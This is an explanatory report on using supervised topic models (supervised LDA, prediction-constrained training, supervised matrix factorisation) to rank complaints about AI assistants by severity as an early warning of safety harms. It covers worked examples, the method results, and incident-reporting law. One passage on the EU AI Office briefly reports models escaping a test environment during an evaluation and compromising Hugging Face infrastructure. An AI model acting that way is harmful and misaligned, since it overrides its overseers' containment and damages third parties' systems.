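# Supervised topic models for sorting user complaints about AI assistants: can themes ranked by severity warn of safety harms early?

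## What it means to sort complaints by severity-ordered themes

A supervised topic model is a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a collection of texts and simultaneously estimates how each theme relates to a score attached to each text. Here, the texts are complaints about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the score is severity. A complaint is any text in which a user reports a problem with a product, from a one-line app review to a filing with a government agency. The output is a list of themes ranked from most to least severe.

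A company with millions of users receives far more complaints than its staff can read, and a ranked list lets them start with the worst. It is harder to know whether a dangerous failure would appear near the top of that list before anyone files a formal report about it. The people who complain are not a representative sample of the people who get hurt, and that alone could make the list fail as an early warning.

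### One complaint, followed through

In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot's support desk: "I asked if I could take ibuprofen with my blood thinner and it told me that was fine. My pharmacist says I could have bled." The software first discards the word order and counts how often each word appears. The complaint becomes one row in a document-term matrix, a table with a row for every complaint and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Most cells in the row hold zero, while those for "ibuprofen", "pharmacist" and "bled" each hold a one. Many systems then replace each count with a weight that is higher when the word is frequent in this complaint and rare in the others, so "pharmacist" gets a higher weight than "told".

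The topic model then reduces the table to a few dozen themes, each a set of words that tend to occur together. One theme's top words might be "dose", "pharmacist", "tablets" and "doctor". The model doesn't name themes, but a person reading those words would call this one "medication advice". The model estimates that this complaint is 80% medication advice and 20% a broader theme of wrong answers.

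A trained reader also has to grade the complaint's severity as minor, moderate, serious or critical, and in this case chooses "serious". These grades are an ordinal response, meaning that they have an order, but nobody can say that "serious" is exactly twice "moderate". The company needs a sample of complaints graded this way so that the model can estimate a number for each theme, called its theme coefficient. The model multiplies each theme's share of a complaint by its coefficient and adds the results to get a severity score. If medication advice has a coefficient of 2.0 and wrong answers 0.5, the complaint scores 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. The model predicts "serious", as the reader did, because the score falls between 1.5, where serious begins, and 2.5, where critical begins.

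Sorting the themes by coefficient gives the severity-ordered list:

| Theme, as a reviewer named it | Theme coefficient | Complaints this week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide | 2.6 | 9 |
| Medication advice | 2.0 | 31 |
| Wrong answers | 0.5 | 2,140 |
| Subscription price | −0.9 | 3,870 |
| Log-in trouble | −1.4 | 4,410 |

Medication advice ranks second of the five themes by severity, though it would rank fourth by volume, so a human reviewer reads its 31 complaints on Monday morning. They might share a cause, such as a new version of the chatbot that no longer warns about drug interactions, or they might be unrelated mistakes. The reviewer can't tell which from the theme's coefficient, because it only measures the theme's association with high severity grades in the sample.

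### What a topic model does, and what supervision adds

*Supervised Topic Models* (Blei and McAuliffe, 2010) defines a topic as a probability distribution over the words of a vocabulary. It builds on latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as if it were written by drawing a mix of topics and then, for each word, picking a topic from the mix and a word from that topic. Although people don't write complaints this way, the model is useful because software can run the process backwards, looking for the topics that would make the observed words most probable.

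Unlike LDA, nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) doesn't assume a process that generates the documents. It approximates the document-term matrix by multiplying two smaller tables, one holding each document's weights on the themes and the other each theme's weights on the words. No entry may be negative, so themes can't cancel each other out, which keeps them readable. Jiang, Powell and MacKay (2026), in *Learning Interpretable Text Signals for Structured Responses*, preferred NMF for short reviews because LDA has to estimate a full mix of topics from very few words. Complaints about chatbots are often a sentence long, so LDA may have the same problem with them.

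In their basic forms, both methods are unsupervised and use only the words in the text, so the themes that best account for the wording may have little to do with severity. Blei and McAuliffe give the example of film reviews, which an unsupervised model may well sort by genre although the rating depends on words like "excellent" and "terrible". Chatbot complaints could similarly split into voice mode, image generation and the phone app, with dangerous advice scattered thinly through all three. A supervised model is also fitted to the severity grades, which pulls the themes towards distinctions that track severity. Blei and McAuliffe say their model can take ordered labels, among other responses. Jiang and colleagues mention severity grades on accounts of adverse medical events as one natural use, though they tested their own model on star ratings.

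An angry tone is not a good substitute for grading severity. Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026), in *What Users Think of Generative AI*, ran an unsupervised topic model and a sentiment classifier over 17,012 app-store reviews of six AI assistants. Reviews about advertising were 91% negative, those about logging in 89%, server reliability 83% and subscription prices 73%. Ranking by tone would put advertising first, and could easily put the calm note about a blood thinner below it.

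Their study also found a weakness that matters more for safety. The topic model worked well on themes that have their own vocabulary, such as account problems, but badly on abstract ones such as trust and privacy, where kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.241. Such a model would therefore probably sort complaints about medication advice, which has its own vocabulary, better than complaints about emotional manipulation, which mostly doesn't.

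### Where complaints arrive

Only the developer can see support tickets and thumbs-down clicks with a comment, and its staff can often look up the conversation behind the complaint. App reviews and social media posts are open to anyone, so academic work relies on them, but both need a lot of cleaning. Hossain and colleagues collected 54,748 reviews and discarded more than two thirds of them as non-English, too short or duplicated. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) used a language model to label 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026.

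Governments have opened channels too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a way for users to contact them. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, it also requires a state office to set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. In the European Union, people can complain to regulators under Article 85 of the AI Act, and the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, may use its powers in response.

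*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted the risks that users of various language models had reported and found that safety made up only 6.39% of the total, with harms from emotional reliance at 0.47%. Reports from these channels don't routinely include a severity grade, so a developer would have to add one.

### Formal incident reports and the duties now in force

A warning is early here if it comes before a formal incident report, meaning either a report that someone makes under a legal or organisational duty or an entry in a recognised incident database.

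The best-known legal duty is Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy, *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious infrastructure disruption.

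Article 73 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending regulation came into force and postponed the parts of the Act that determine which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves those parts to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but leaves Article 73's date unchanged. On a plain reading, the reporting duty is in force but no systems legally fall under it yet. Orrick's law firm summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes the change simply as a delay of the high-risk obligations, which is probably how most companies will read it.

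Many chatbots would fall outside Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing credit among the high-risk uses, and an assistant that answers everyday questions is not high-risk merely because it is a chatbot. The duty that applies now is Article 55(1)(c), which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. The office has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August.

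One incident has already reached the office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during an internal evaluation, so complaints from ordinary chatbot users would have been unlikely to reveal it.

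California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that the law covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that "catastrophic risk" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loss of control of a model also counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, but one person's bleed after bad drug advice very likely does not count.

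Outsiders also cannot check a complaint model against these filings. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the state's anonymised yearly summaries begin only in 2027. Under both the Californian rule and Article 73, the 15 days run from when the company learns of the incident, so a complaint that sits unread in a support queue may never trigger the deadline.

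Most researchers can only check a complaint model's warnings against incident databases. The largest, the AI Incident Database, has logged more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, points out that it depends on journalism, so it over-represents harms that attract attention and misses those that aren't single events, such as the slow effect of AI companions on relationships. Incidents can also be reported late. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 incidents involving self-driving cars. If a complaint model detects a harm four months before it appears in such a database, the lead may be due only to late reporting.

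### Making "early warning" testable

Lead time is the number of days between a warning from complaints and the first formal incident report or official action on the same harm. If the medication theme crosses an alert line on 3 March and the company files a report on 14 April, the lead time is 42 days. This lead time is valid only if the analyst fitted the model to complaints that existed on 3 March, because a model fitted to the whole year's complaints would have learned from complaints made after the warning.

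Lead time means little without the number of false alarms per week, because an alarm that goes off constantly will precede any harm that occurs. Raw counts easily produce false alarms. Abraham and colleagues list three things that a count of incidents mixes together: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is (the exposure), and how readily people report. If a chatbot's users double, complaints about medication should roughly double even if the chatbot hasn't changed. An alert therefore has to use a rate, such as complaints per million conversations.

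The share of known harms caught is the fraction of confirmed harms that the model flagged before they were confirmed. This somewhat overstates the model's performance because it leaves out harms that nobody ever confirmed. Reviewers also need time to check the flagged themes. If they read 25 complaints in each of twelve themes a week, at four minutes per complaint, they spend 20 hours.

A developer can catch more harms, and catch them earlier, by lowering the alert threshold, but this also causes more false alarms and takes more staff time. Probably no threshold makes the reviewer unnecessary. Abraham and colleagues built an automatic pipeline to judge whether a type of AI incident was rare, spreading or established, found it inadequate alone, and recommended that a panel of experts use the statistics to decide.

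### Three claims that need separate evidence

The proposal rests on three claims, and it is easy to mistake support for one of them for support for all.

Sorting complaints can warn of a harm only if the complaints mention it. In the invented case they did, because a pharmacist caught the error and the user reported it. A user who was hospitalised and never connected it with the chatbot would not have written, and users who enjoy the behaviour that harms them may not complain either. No model can correct this selection bias.

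The model also has to find the signal. Thirty-one complaints in a week of more than ten thousand contribute very little to the word table, and a model with too few themes may group them under "wrong answers", where a coefficient of 0.5 would hide their severity.

To give early warning, the model also has to find a theme before the harm is formally reported. Readers need days to grade a sample, a company may refit its model only once a month, and a new theme may need many more complaints before the model can distinguish it from similar themes.

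As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a supervised topic model with ordinal severity grades to complaints about AI assistants. Hossain and colleagues studied such complaints, but without severity grades or supervision. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026) applied ordinary LDA, which is also unsupervised, to 65,948 reviews. An article from the IEEE Computer Society proposes a similar idea, using topic modelling on assistants' logs to find safety signals, but does not test it. The evidence has to come from tests of the method's separate parts on other kinds of text, and from older complaint systems for drugs and cars, where researchers can compare the date of a complaint with the date someone acted.

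## Supervised LDA, tested on film reviews and Senate amendments

Blei and McAuliffe tested how well supervised LDA could predict critics' star ratings from newspaper film reviews and a measure of political leaning from US Senate amendments. Neither score concerns safety, but the method works the same way whatever the score measures. It predicted both scores to some extent, though on film reviews it did barely better than a much simpler method. Later work found a flaw in how the method is trained that would probably be worse with severity grades.

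### The model, step by step

Supervised LDA describes how a document and its score might have come about together. Suppose the themes and their coefficients already exist. The model then generates one complaint in three steps, the first two of which are ordinary LDA:

1. Draw the complaint's theme proportions, for instance 75% medication advice and 25% wrong answers. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating shares that add up to one.
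2. For each word position, draw a theme according to those proportions, then draw a word from that theme.
3. Count the share of positions that each theme actually received, use those shares to weight the theme coefficients, and draw the response from a distribution that depends on the weighted total.

If the invented complaint about a blood thinner has ten words left after cleaning, eight of them from the medication advice theme, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the total is 1.7, as before. Step 3 is a generalised linear model, one of a family of regressions that includes ordinary linear regression for continuous scores, logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. Unusually for a regression, the inputs are not observed, so the software has to infer the theme shares from the words.

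Step 3 uses the share that occurred (0.8), not the proportion from step 1 (0.75). If it used the proportion, and there were enough themes, some themes could end up explaining only the response and others only the words. Blei and McAuliffe cite earlier work in which this split made predictions worse. It would also be useless for complaints, because a reviewer couldn't interpret a theme that predicted severity but accounted for none of the words.

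The regression has no intercept because the theme shares add up to one. With a continuous response, a theme's coefficient is therefore the predicted score of a document entirely about that theme.

### Fitting it to real text

Software can't run this process backwards exactly, because 20 themes can be assigned to 150 words in 20^150 ways. Blei and McAuliffe use an approximation called variational expectation-maximisation (variational EM), which alternates between two steps.

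In the first step, the software holds the themes and coefficients fixed. It gives each word a set of probabilities over the themes, such as 90% medication advice for "bled", and adjusts them to fit the document's words and response. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats the theme assignments of different words as independent. In the second step, it holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates each theme's word probabilities from the expected counts. It also re-estimates the coefficients by regressing the responses on the expected theme shares. Each round raises a lower bound on the log-probability of all the words and responses together. Blei and McAuliffe stopped when the bound changed by less than 0.01%. The procedure finds only a local optimum, so a different starting point can give different themes.

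The response affects the themes through the first step. For a continuous response with normally distributed errors, the log-probability that word w belongs to theme k is, up to a constant and with the terms slightly rearranged:

log φₖ = E[log θₖ] + log βₖ(w) + (ηₖ / Nδ)(y − r) − ηₖ² / (2N²δ)

Here θₖ is the theme's proportion in the document, βₖ(w) is the word's probability under the theme, ηₖ is the theme coefficient, N is the number of words, δ is the variance of the response, y is the actual response, and r is what the document's other words contribute to the predicted response. The first two terms are the same as in ordinary LDA. The third, which is new, moves the word towards themes with high coefficients if the complaint is more severe than its other words predict (y − r is positive), and towards themes with low coefficients if it is milder. The last term is a small correction.

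Suppose grades run from 0 for minor to 3 for critical, the reader graded a complaint 2, the predicted grade from the other words is 1.1, and the variance is 0.5. The word "bled" could belong to the medication advice topic, which has a coefficient of 2.0, or to the wrong answers topic, which has a coefficient of 0.5. In a ten-word complaint, the grade multiplies the odds in favour of medication advice by about 1.26. In a 150-word complaint, the multiplier is only 1.02, because the grade's effect on each word shrinks as the document gets longer.

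A new complaint has no grade y yet, so the software drops the response terms and assigns words to themes as ordinary LDA would. The readers' grades can help with new complaints only if they changed the themes and coefficients during training. Much of the later criticism concerns this limitation.

### Replacing the continuous score with ordered grades

Blei and McAuliffe work out the full algorithm only for counts and continuous scores, not for ordered labels. A developer could number the severity grades 0 to 3 and treat them as continuous, but that would assume equal steps between grades.

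A cumulative model avoids the assumption. It supposes that each complaint has a hidden continuous severity, equal to the weighted total from step 3 plus random noise, and that the reader's grade records which interval the hidden value falls in. The boundaries between intervals are cut-points, which the software estimates from the data. As *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) sets out, a scale with L grades needs L − 1 cut-points in increasing order, so four severity grades need three. If m is the weighted total and c is the cut-point at the top of a grade, then

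P(this grade or lower) = F(c − m)

where F is the cumulative curve of the noise. A normal curve gives the cumulative probit model and a logistic curve gives the cumulative logit. The two usually lead to similar predictions.

For the blood-thinner complaint, with m = 1.7 and cut-points at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the probit version gives a 12% chance of minor, 31% of moderate, 37% of serious and 21% of critical. "Serious" is the best guess, as in the simpler calculation, but a safety team may care more about the 21% chance that the complaint is critical. The team could send every complaint with more than a 20% chance of being critical to a reviewer, even when the most likely grade is lower.

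The cut-points serve as the intercept. If the software added 1 to every theme coefficient and every cut-point, neither the predictions nor the ranking of the themes would change. A coefficient of 2.0 therefore means little by itself, and only its distance from the cut-points and the other coefficients matters.

Fitting the ordered version needs only a modest change to the algorithm. *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025) describes the hidden severity as an ordinary linear regression with a variance of one. The software can therefore estimate a hidden value for each graded complaint, within the interval for its grade, and use it in place of y in the word-assignment formula. In *DOLDA*, Magnusson, Jonsson and Villani (2016) built a supervised topic model for unordered categories in much the same way. Their word-assignment formula has the same form, including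 the division by document length.

The usual cumulative model gives each theme a single coefficient, which moves the hidden severity by the same amount at every grade boundary. This assumption could cause problems with complaints. Conversations about suicide, for example, might produce many minor complaints about the chatbot repeating a helpline number and a few critical ones about encouragement to self-harm. If the model had too few themes to separate the two groups, one coefficient would place the combined theme in the middle and describe neither group well.

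### The film and Senate results

The film data contained 5,006 reviews. Blei and McAuliffe removed words that appeared in more than a quarter of the reviews or in fewer than five of them, which left 2,180 distinct words and about 180 words per review. They took logarithms of the star ratings and treated the results as continuous, so this was not a test of the ordered version.

The Senate data covered 288 amendments from the 109th Congress and 213 from the 110th. A statistical analysis of the votes gave each amendment a number for how strongly, and in which direction, it divided senators along a political spectrum. The task was to predict this number, the response, from the amendment's text alone.

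Blei and McAuliffe fitted the model on four fifths of the documents, predicted the scores of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every document had a prediction. They measured accuracy by predictive R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They compared supervised LDA with the lasso, a linear regression on word frequencies that sets the coefficients of most words to zero.

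| Texts | Documents | Supervised LDA | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5,006 | 0.432 | 0.426 |
| 109th Senate amendments | 288 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 110th Senate amendments | 213 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Supervised LDA also beat the two-stage alternative, which finds themes with ordinary LDA and then runs a regression on them, on all three sets.

The film result is close to a tie. The Senate gains look much larger, but each test fold in the 110th Senate held only about 43 amendments, so chance could explain much of the gap. Both methods' scores are also slightly inflated, because Blei and McAuliffe report the best score for each over a range of settings. Dai and Storkey (2014), in *The supervised hierarchical Dirichlet process*, read the original results as only slightly better than the lasso. Magnusson and colleagues similarly say that most supervised topic models predict just slightly better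 than a standard classifier using word frequencies.

So readable themes are a better reason to use supervised LDA on complaints than improved prediction. In a 12-theme model of the film reviews, words such as "powerful" and "complex" appeared in a theme with a high positive coefficient, and "waste" and "unbearable" in one with a strongly negative coefficient. A lasso would give a safety team a long list of weighted words, while a theme would give them a group of complaints to read. Magnusson and colleagues cite a study of bug-finding software in which programmers quickly disregarded tools whose conclusions they couldn't follow, and the same could easily happen with safety alerts.

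The Senate themes were harder to read, and Blei and McAuliffe suggest this is because a senator's vote depends on much more than the amendment's text. Severity might fall between film ratings and Senate votes in how much it depends on the text. The words "my pharmacist says I could have bled" carry a lot of information about severity, but a reader may also grade on facts the user left out, such as age or dose. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) notes that newer neural models of this type still produce unlabelled word lists.

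Predictive R-squared is also not quite the right measure for an early warning, because it averages the error over all documents and nearly all complaints are minor. A model could score well by separating log-in trouble from wrong answers while missing every critical complaint.

### How 150 words outweigh one grade

Supervised LDA looks for themes that make both the words and the response probable, but a document has many words and only one response. A rough calculation shows the size of this imbalance. Statisticians can measure how badly a model predicts an event as −ln p nats, where p is the probability the model gave it, so less likely events score higher. If a model gives the average word a probability of one in a thousand, a reasonable assumption for ordinary text, each word scores about 6.9 nats and a 150-word complaint scores about 1,035. A severity grade that the model can only guess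 at, with four equally likely options, adds ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, which is 0.13% of the total.

Predicting a complaint's words 1% better raises the model's log-likelihood by about 10 nats, while predicting its grade perfectly raises it by at most 1.4. Fitting the model will usually produce themes about product features rather than danger, because product features affect far more of the words.

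The problem gets worse when readers have graded only some of the complaints. The invented company received 10,460 complaints in a week. If its staff graded 500 of them and every complaint had 150 words, the grades would make up about 0.03% of all the words and grades combined. Blei and McAuliffe warned that a model fitted to partly labelled text needs care to give the labels enough influence.

Hughes, Elibol and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised topic models for clinical interpretability*, saw the effect in hospital records. They treated each patient's diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions as the words, and tried to predict which of 16 antidepressants would work for that patient. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With the label at its ordinary weight, the AUC for each drug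 was within 0.03 of that for a model that ignored the labels. A plain logistic regression on the raw counts did better than every version of their topic model on 12 of the 16 drugs.

Hughes, Hope and colleagues (2017) point out in *Prediction-Constrained Topic Models for Antidepressant Recommendation* that even correct Bayesian inference in supervised LDA will all but ignore the labels when the words greatly outnumber them. This would do no harm if documents came from a topic model and its themes determined the label, because the themes that best explain the words would also predict the label. But real complaints don't come from a topic model, so training mostly reduces the model's errors on the words rather than on the labels.

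This seems at odds with Blei and McAuliffe's finding that supervision helped on every data set. The type of response may partly explain the difference. With a continuous score, the model can lower its estimate of the variance δ, which penalizes errors more heavily and gives the response more influence. A four-grade label limits that influence, since even perfect prediction improves the log-likelihood by only about 1.4 nats per label over guessing. The number of themes probably matters too. Hughes and colleagues cite a survey of clinical prediction tasks in which supervised topic models offered little or no improvement over the two-stage method, particularly with more than about ten themes. A developer would need more than ten to give medication advice its own theme.

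### Why repeating the label doesn't cure it

An obvious remedy is to count each label many times, as if a reader had graded the complaint "serious" a hundred times. In *How to Supervise Topic Models*, Zhang and Kjellström found on synthetic data and computer-vision tasks that supervision needs some kind of boost to have an effect.

Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017) argue in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* that repeating a document's label strengthens the label's link to the themes rather than to the words. During training, the software works out a document's themes from its words and its label together. If the label "serious" is repeated a hundred times, the software will assign the complaint to a serious theme whatever its words are, and then record that the theme predicts the label very well. A new complaint has no label, so the software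 has to work out its themes from the words alone, and these may not lead to the serious theme.

Suppose that, based on its words alone, a complaint has a 10% chance of belonging to a theme that always means "serious" and a 90% chance of belonging to one that never does. If the correct grade is "serious", the model gives it a probability of 0.1, which is a loss of 2.3 nats. Repeating the label 100 times leaves the loss at 2.3 nats, because the serious theme predicts all 100 copies with certainty. The repetition therefore does nothing more to train the model to link the words to the right theme.

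Hughes and colleagues show the failure with six points, at positions 1 to 6 on a line, where points 2, 4 and 5 are positive. The model has to describe the points with two bell-shaped clusters and then predict each point's label from its position. When the labels are repeated many times in training, the best fit puts the three positives in one cluster and the three negatives in the other. These clusters have almost the same centre, about 3.7 and 3.3, so position is a poor guide to which cluster a point belongs to, and the model gets two of the six labels wrong. A narrow cluster around 4 and 5 with a wide one for the other points would get only one wrong, but training with repeated labels doesn't produce that solution.

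### Prediction-constrained training

Their alternative is to state directly what the model should be able to do. Prediction-constrained training looks for the themes that best explain the words, but accepts only themes that can predict the labels from the words alone to a set standard. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log p(words) subject to −Σ log p(label | words) ≤ ε

where the sums run over the documents and ε is the largest total prediction error that the developer will tolerate. In practice the software solves an equivalent problem without the constraint, minimising

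−Σ [ log p(words) + λ log p(label | words) ]

for some weight λ. At λ = 1 this is ordinary supervised LDA. Raising λ multiplies the whole cost of predicting the label from the words, so in the example with the 10% chance, a weight of 100 turns 2.3 nats into 230. The software can reduce that cost only by changing the themes so that the words lead to the right one.

Hughes and colleagues recommend starting with λ near the average document's word count and trying values such as 10, 100 and 1,000. With λ = 150 and complaints of 150 words, the severity grade's share of the objective rises from 0.13% to about 17%. To make training match real use, they compute each document's theme shares from its words alone, in about a hundred small steps. They then adjust the themes by tracing the prediction error back through those steps. This is slow, and some of their runs took up to 48 hours.

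Of the experiments Hughes, Hope and colleagues (2018) report in *Semi-Supervised Prediction-Constrained Topic Models*, the most relevant to safety complaints uses artificial data. They generated 500 documents from a nine-word vocabulary, using four themes unrelated to the label. Then they marked about a fifth of the documents as positive and added a single signal word to each of those. A model could predict the label perfectly from that word alone, just as "bled" might identify a serious complaint even if most of its words were about something else. Of the methods compared, only prediction-constrained training with λ of 10 or more produced a theme concentrated on the signal word. Standard supervised LDA found much the same themes as unsupervised LDA, and repeating the label led to terrible predictions. A method that optimised only prediction predicted the label well, but its themes no longer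 described the documents.

The gains on real data are smaller. The larger 2017 study used the records of 64,431 patients and covered ten antidepressants. Prediction-constrained training had a higher AUC than unsupervised LDA for all ten drugs and than logistic regression for nine, but its scores were only between 0.59 and 0.71. On reviews of 23,159 restaurants, where the labels were facts such as whether the restaurant delivers or has wifi, the average AUC was 0.867 for unsupervised LDA, 0.879 for prediction-constrained training with λ = 1,000, and 0.896 for logistic regression. A developer that only wanted to predict severity would often do as well or better with logistic regression, which takes much less computation.

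The method did have a clear advantage when labels were scarce. Hughes and colleagues hid most of the labels for about 4,000 film reviews. With 100 themes and labels on only 200 or 400 reviews (5% or 10%), prediction-constrained training beat every other method, including logistic regression. It could still learn from the wording of the unlabelled reviews, which logistic regression can't use. Readers will never grade the severity of most of a company's complaints, so this is probably the best argument for the method here. However, 200 graded complaints might include only one or two critical ones, whereas 200 film reviews split fairly evenly between good and bad. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) reports that supervised topic models can be unreliable when there are few documents.

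The themes also made more sense to experts than those of the purely predictive method. For the antidepressant bupropion, the theme that best predicted success was about migraine, which gave doctors something to discuss. A clinical collaborator found little coherence in the purely predictive method's themes.

Unstable fits could make weekly monitoring difficult. Hughes and colleagues needed many random restarts, and in one case even the best of ten gave a poor solution. They also found that a small change in λ could produce very different themes. If refitting on new complaints has a similar effect, a "medication advice" theme might exist in March and be split across three other themes in April, and the company couldn't tell whether complaints about medication advice were rising. It would have to keep the themes fixed for a while and accept that a new kind of harm might not have a theme yet.

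### Long complaints and short ones

Complaints vary in length far more than film reviews do. Some users write one line, and others paste in the whole conversation. With the same assumption of 6.9 nats per word, the grade's share of the objective changes a great deal:

| Type of complaint | Words | Cost of the words, in nats | Grade's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line review | 15 | 104 | 1.3% |
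| Detailed email | 150 | 1,035 | 0.13% |
| Email with a pasted chat | 3,000 | 20,700 | 0.007% |

A single pasted chat counts for as much as 200 one-line reviews when the software fits themes to the words. A few hundred such chats could fill the list of themes with chat topics such as recipes, homework and travel. A larger λ would help, but prediction-constrained training uses one λ for all documents, and a value that suits the pasted chats would be far too large for the one-line reviews. Hughes and colleagues mention giving each document its own weight but leave that for later research.

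The averaging in step 3 causes a second problem with long complaints, which no value of λ fixes. The more chat a user pastes in as evidence, the less a short dangerous passage raises the predicted severity. Suppose a user pastes in 3,000 words, and the dangerous part is 20 words about stopping a medicine. Medication advice then has a share of 0.7%. If the rest of the chat belongs to a theme with a coefficient of 0.5, the predicted severity rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, and the complaint looks like any other about wrong answers.

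The simplest remedy is to separate the user's own message from the pasted chat before fitting the model, and to estimate severity mainly from the message. The chat could be split into shorter passages, each with its own theme shares, so that one alarming passage can stand out. Blei and McAuliffe note that the regression can take inputs besides the themes, so the developer could add one for whether the user attached a conversation. The developer could also keep irrelevant words from shaping the themes. *Prediction Focused Topic Models via Feature Selection* (2019) does this and reports more coherent themes than existing methods, with competitive accuracy. Nobody seems to have tried any of these methods on complaints about chatbots.

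The grade has more weight in short complaints, but a single word can change the result. In a 12-word complaint, moving one word from the wrong-answers topic to the medication-advice topic changes their shares by 8 percentage points each and the predicted severity by about 0.13. A typing error or an unusual drug name could cause such a change. Hughes and colleagues discarded film reviews with fewer than 20 words after cleaning, a rule that would exclude a large share of app-store complaints. Supervised LDA scored poorly when Jiang and colleagues fitted it to short app reviews.

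## Supervised matrix factorisation, tested on travel-app and teacher reviews

*Single Stage Prediction with Embedded Topic Modeling of Online Reviews* (Mankad, Hu and Gopal, 2018) is the closest precedent for ranking complaints about AI assistants by severity. Its method found themes in 104,816 reviews of the travel apps Expedia, Kayak and TripAdvisor while learning how each theme related to the star rating. The method uses NMF rather than LDA and treats the stars as ordered grades. It predicted ratings about as well as the lasso and gave fairly readable themes. Mankad, Hu and Gopal didn't test whether fitting the model again would put the themes in the same order, and there are several reasons to expect that it often wouldn't.

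### Themes that only have to predict the rating

The method starts from the document-term matrix X and a column of ratings Y. It looks for a table of loadings Λ, which sets how strongly each word counts towards each theme, and a list of theme coefficients β. Multiplying a review's row x by Λ gives its weight on each theme. Multiplying those weights by the coefficients and adding them up gives its theme score, xΛβ. In the simplest version, which treats ratings as continuous, the software minimises

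‖Y − XΛβ‖² subject to Λ ≥ 0

This is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The loadings can't be negative, which keeps the themes readable, but the coefficients can.

Unlike ordinary NMF, this objective has no term for rebuilding the document-term matrix from the themes, so the words matter only insofar as they predict the grade. In supervised LDA, the 150 words of a complaint can easily outweigh its one grade. The software also computes the theme weights from the words alone, both in training and for new reviews, so it avoids the failure that Hughes and colleagues found when they repeated labels.

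The drawback is that the simple objective barely constrains which words are grouped into a theme. Suppose an ordinary linear regression gives every word a coefficient, such as +0.4 for "love" and −0.7 for "crashes". Two themes can reproduce that regression exactly, one containing all the words with positive coefficients and a theme coefficient of +1, and the other containing all the words with negative coefficients and a theme coefficient of −1. With five themes, there are endless equally good ways to divide up the words, so the result depends on where the algorithm starts and stops.

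The version that Mankad and colleagues fitted to the travel apps uses more information to group words. It keeps the same loadings throughout but gives each app its own coefficients in each quarter. It then groups words whose links to the rating rise and fall together across apps and quarters. This suits software faults, because a bad release should make "crashes" and "glitch" more damaging to ratings at the same time. "Ibuprofen" and "pharmacist" would form a theme only if a developer had graded enough complaints, over enough periods, to show that the two words' links to severity move together.

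### The alternating algorithm

The algorithm starts with random coefficients and repeats two steps:

1. Hold the loadings fixed and find the coefficients by ordinary least squares, β = (ΛᵀXᵀXΛ)⁻¹ΛᵀXᵀY.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed and move the loadings a short distance in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Then set any negative loading to zero. In symbols, Λ ← max(0, Λ − γ(XᵀXΛββᵀ − XᵀYβᵀ)), where γ is the step size.

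The software accepts a step size only if it reduces the error enough. In Mankad and colleagues' experiments, the error usually settled within 15 rounds. As with supervised LDA, the algorithm stops when no small change would improve the solution, so it may miss a better one.

### The continuation-ratio model, with severity grades

For ordered ratings, Mankad and colleagues replaced the squared error with a continuation-ratio model. It treats a rating as the outcome of a series of yes-or-no questions. Is this a one-star review? If not, is it a two-star review? The series continues until the answer is yes or only five stars remain. The formula at each step is

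logit P(Y = k | Y ≥ k) = αₖ + xΛβ

where logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)) and αₖ is the cut-point for step k. They chose this over the cumulative model mainly because ordinary logistic regression software can fit it, and they cite several researchers who found that the two give very similar results.

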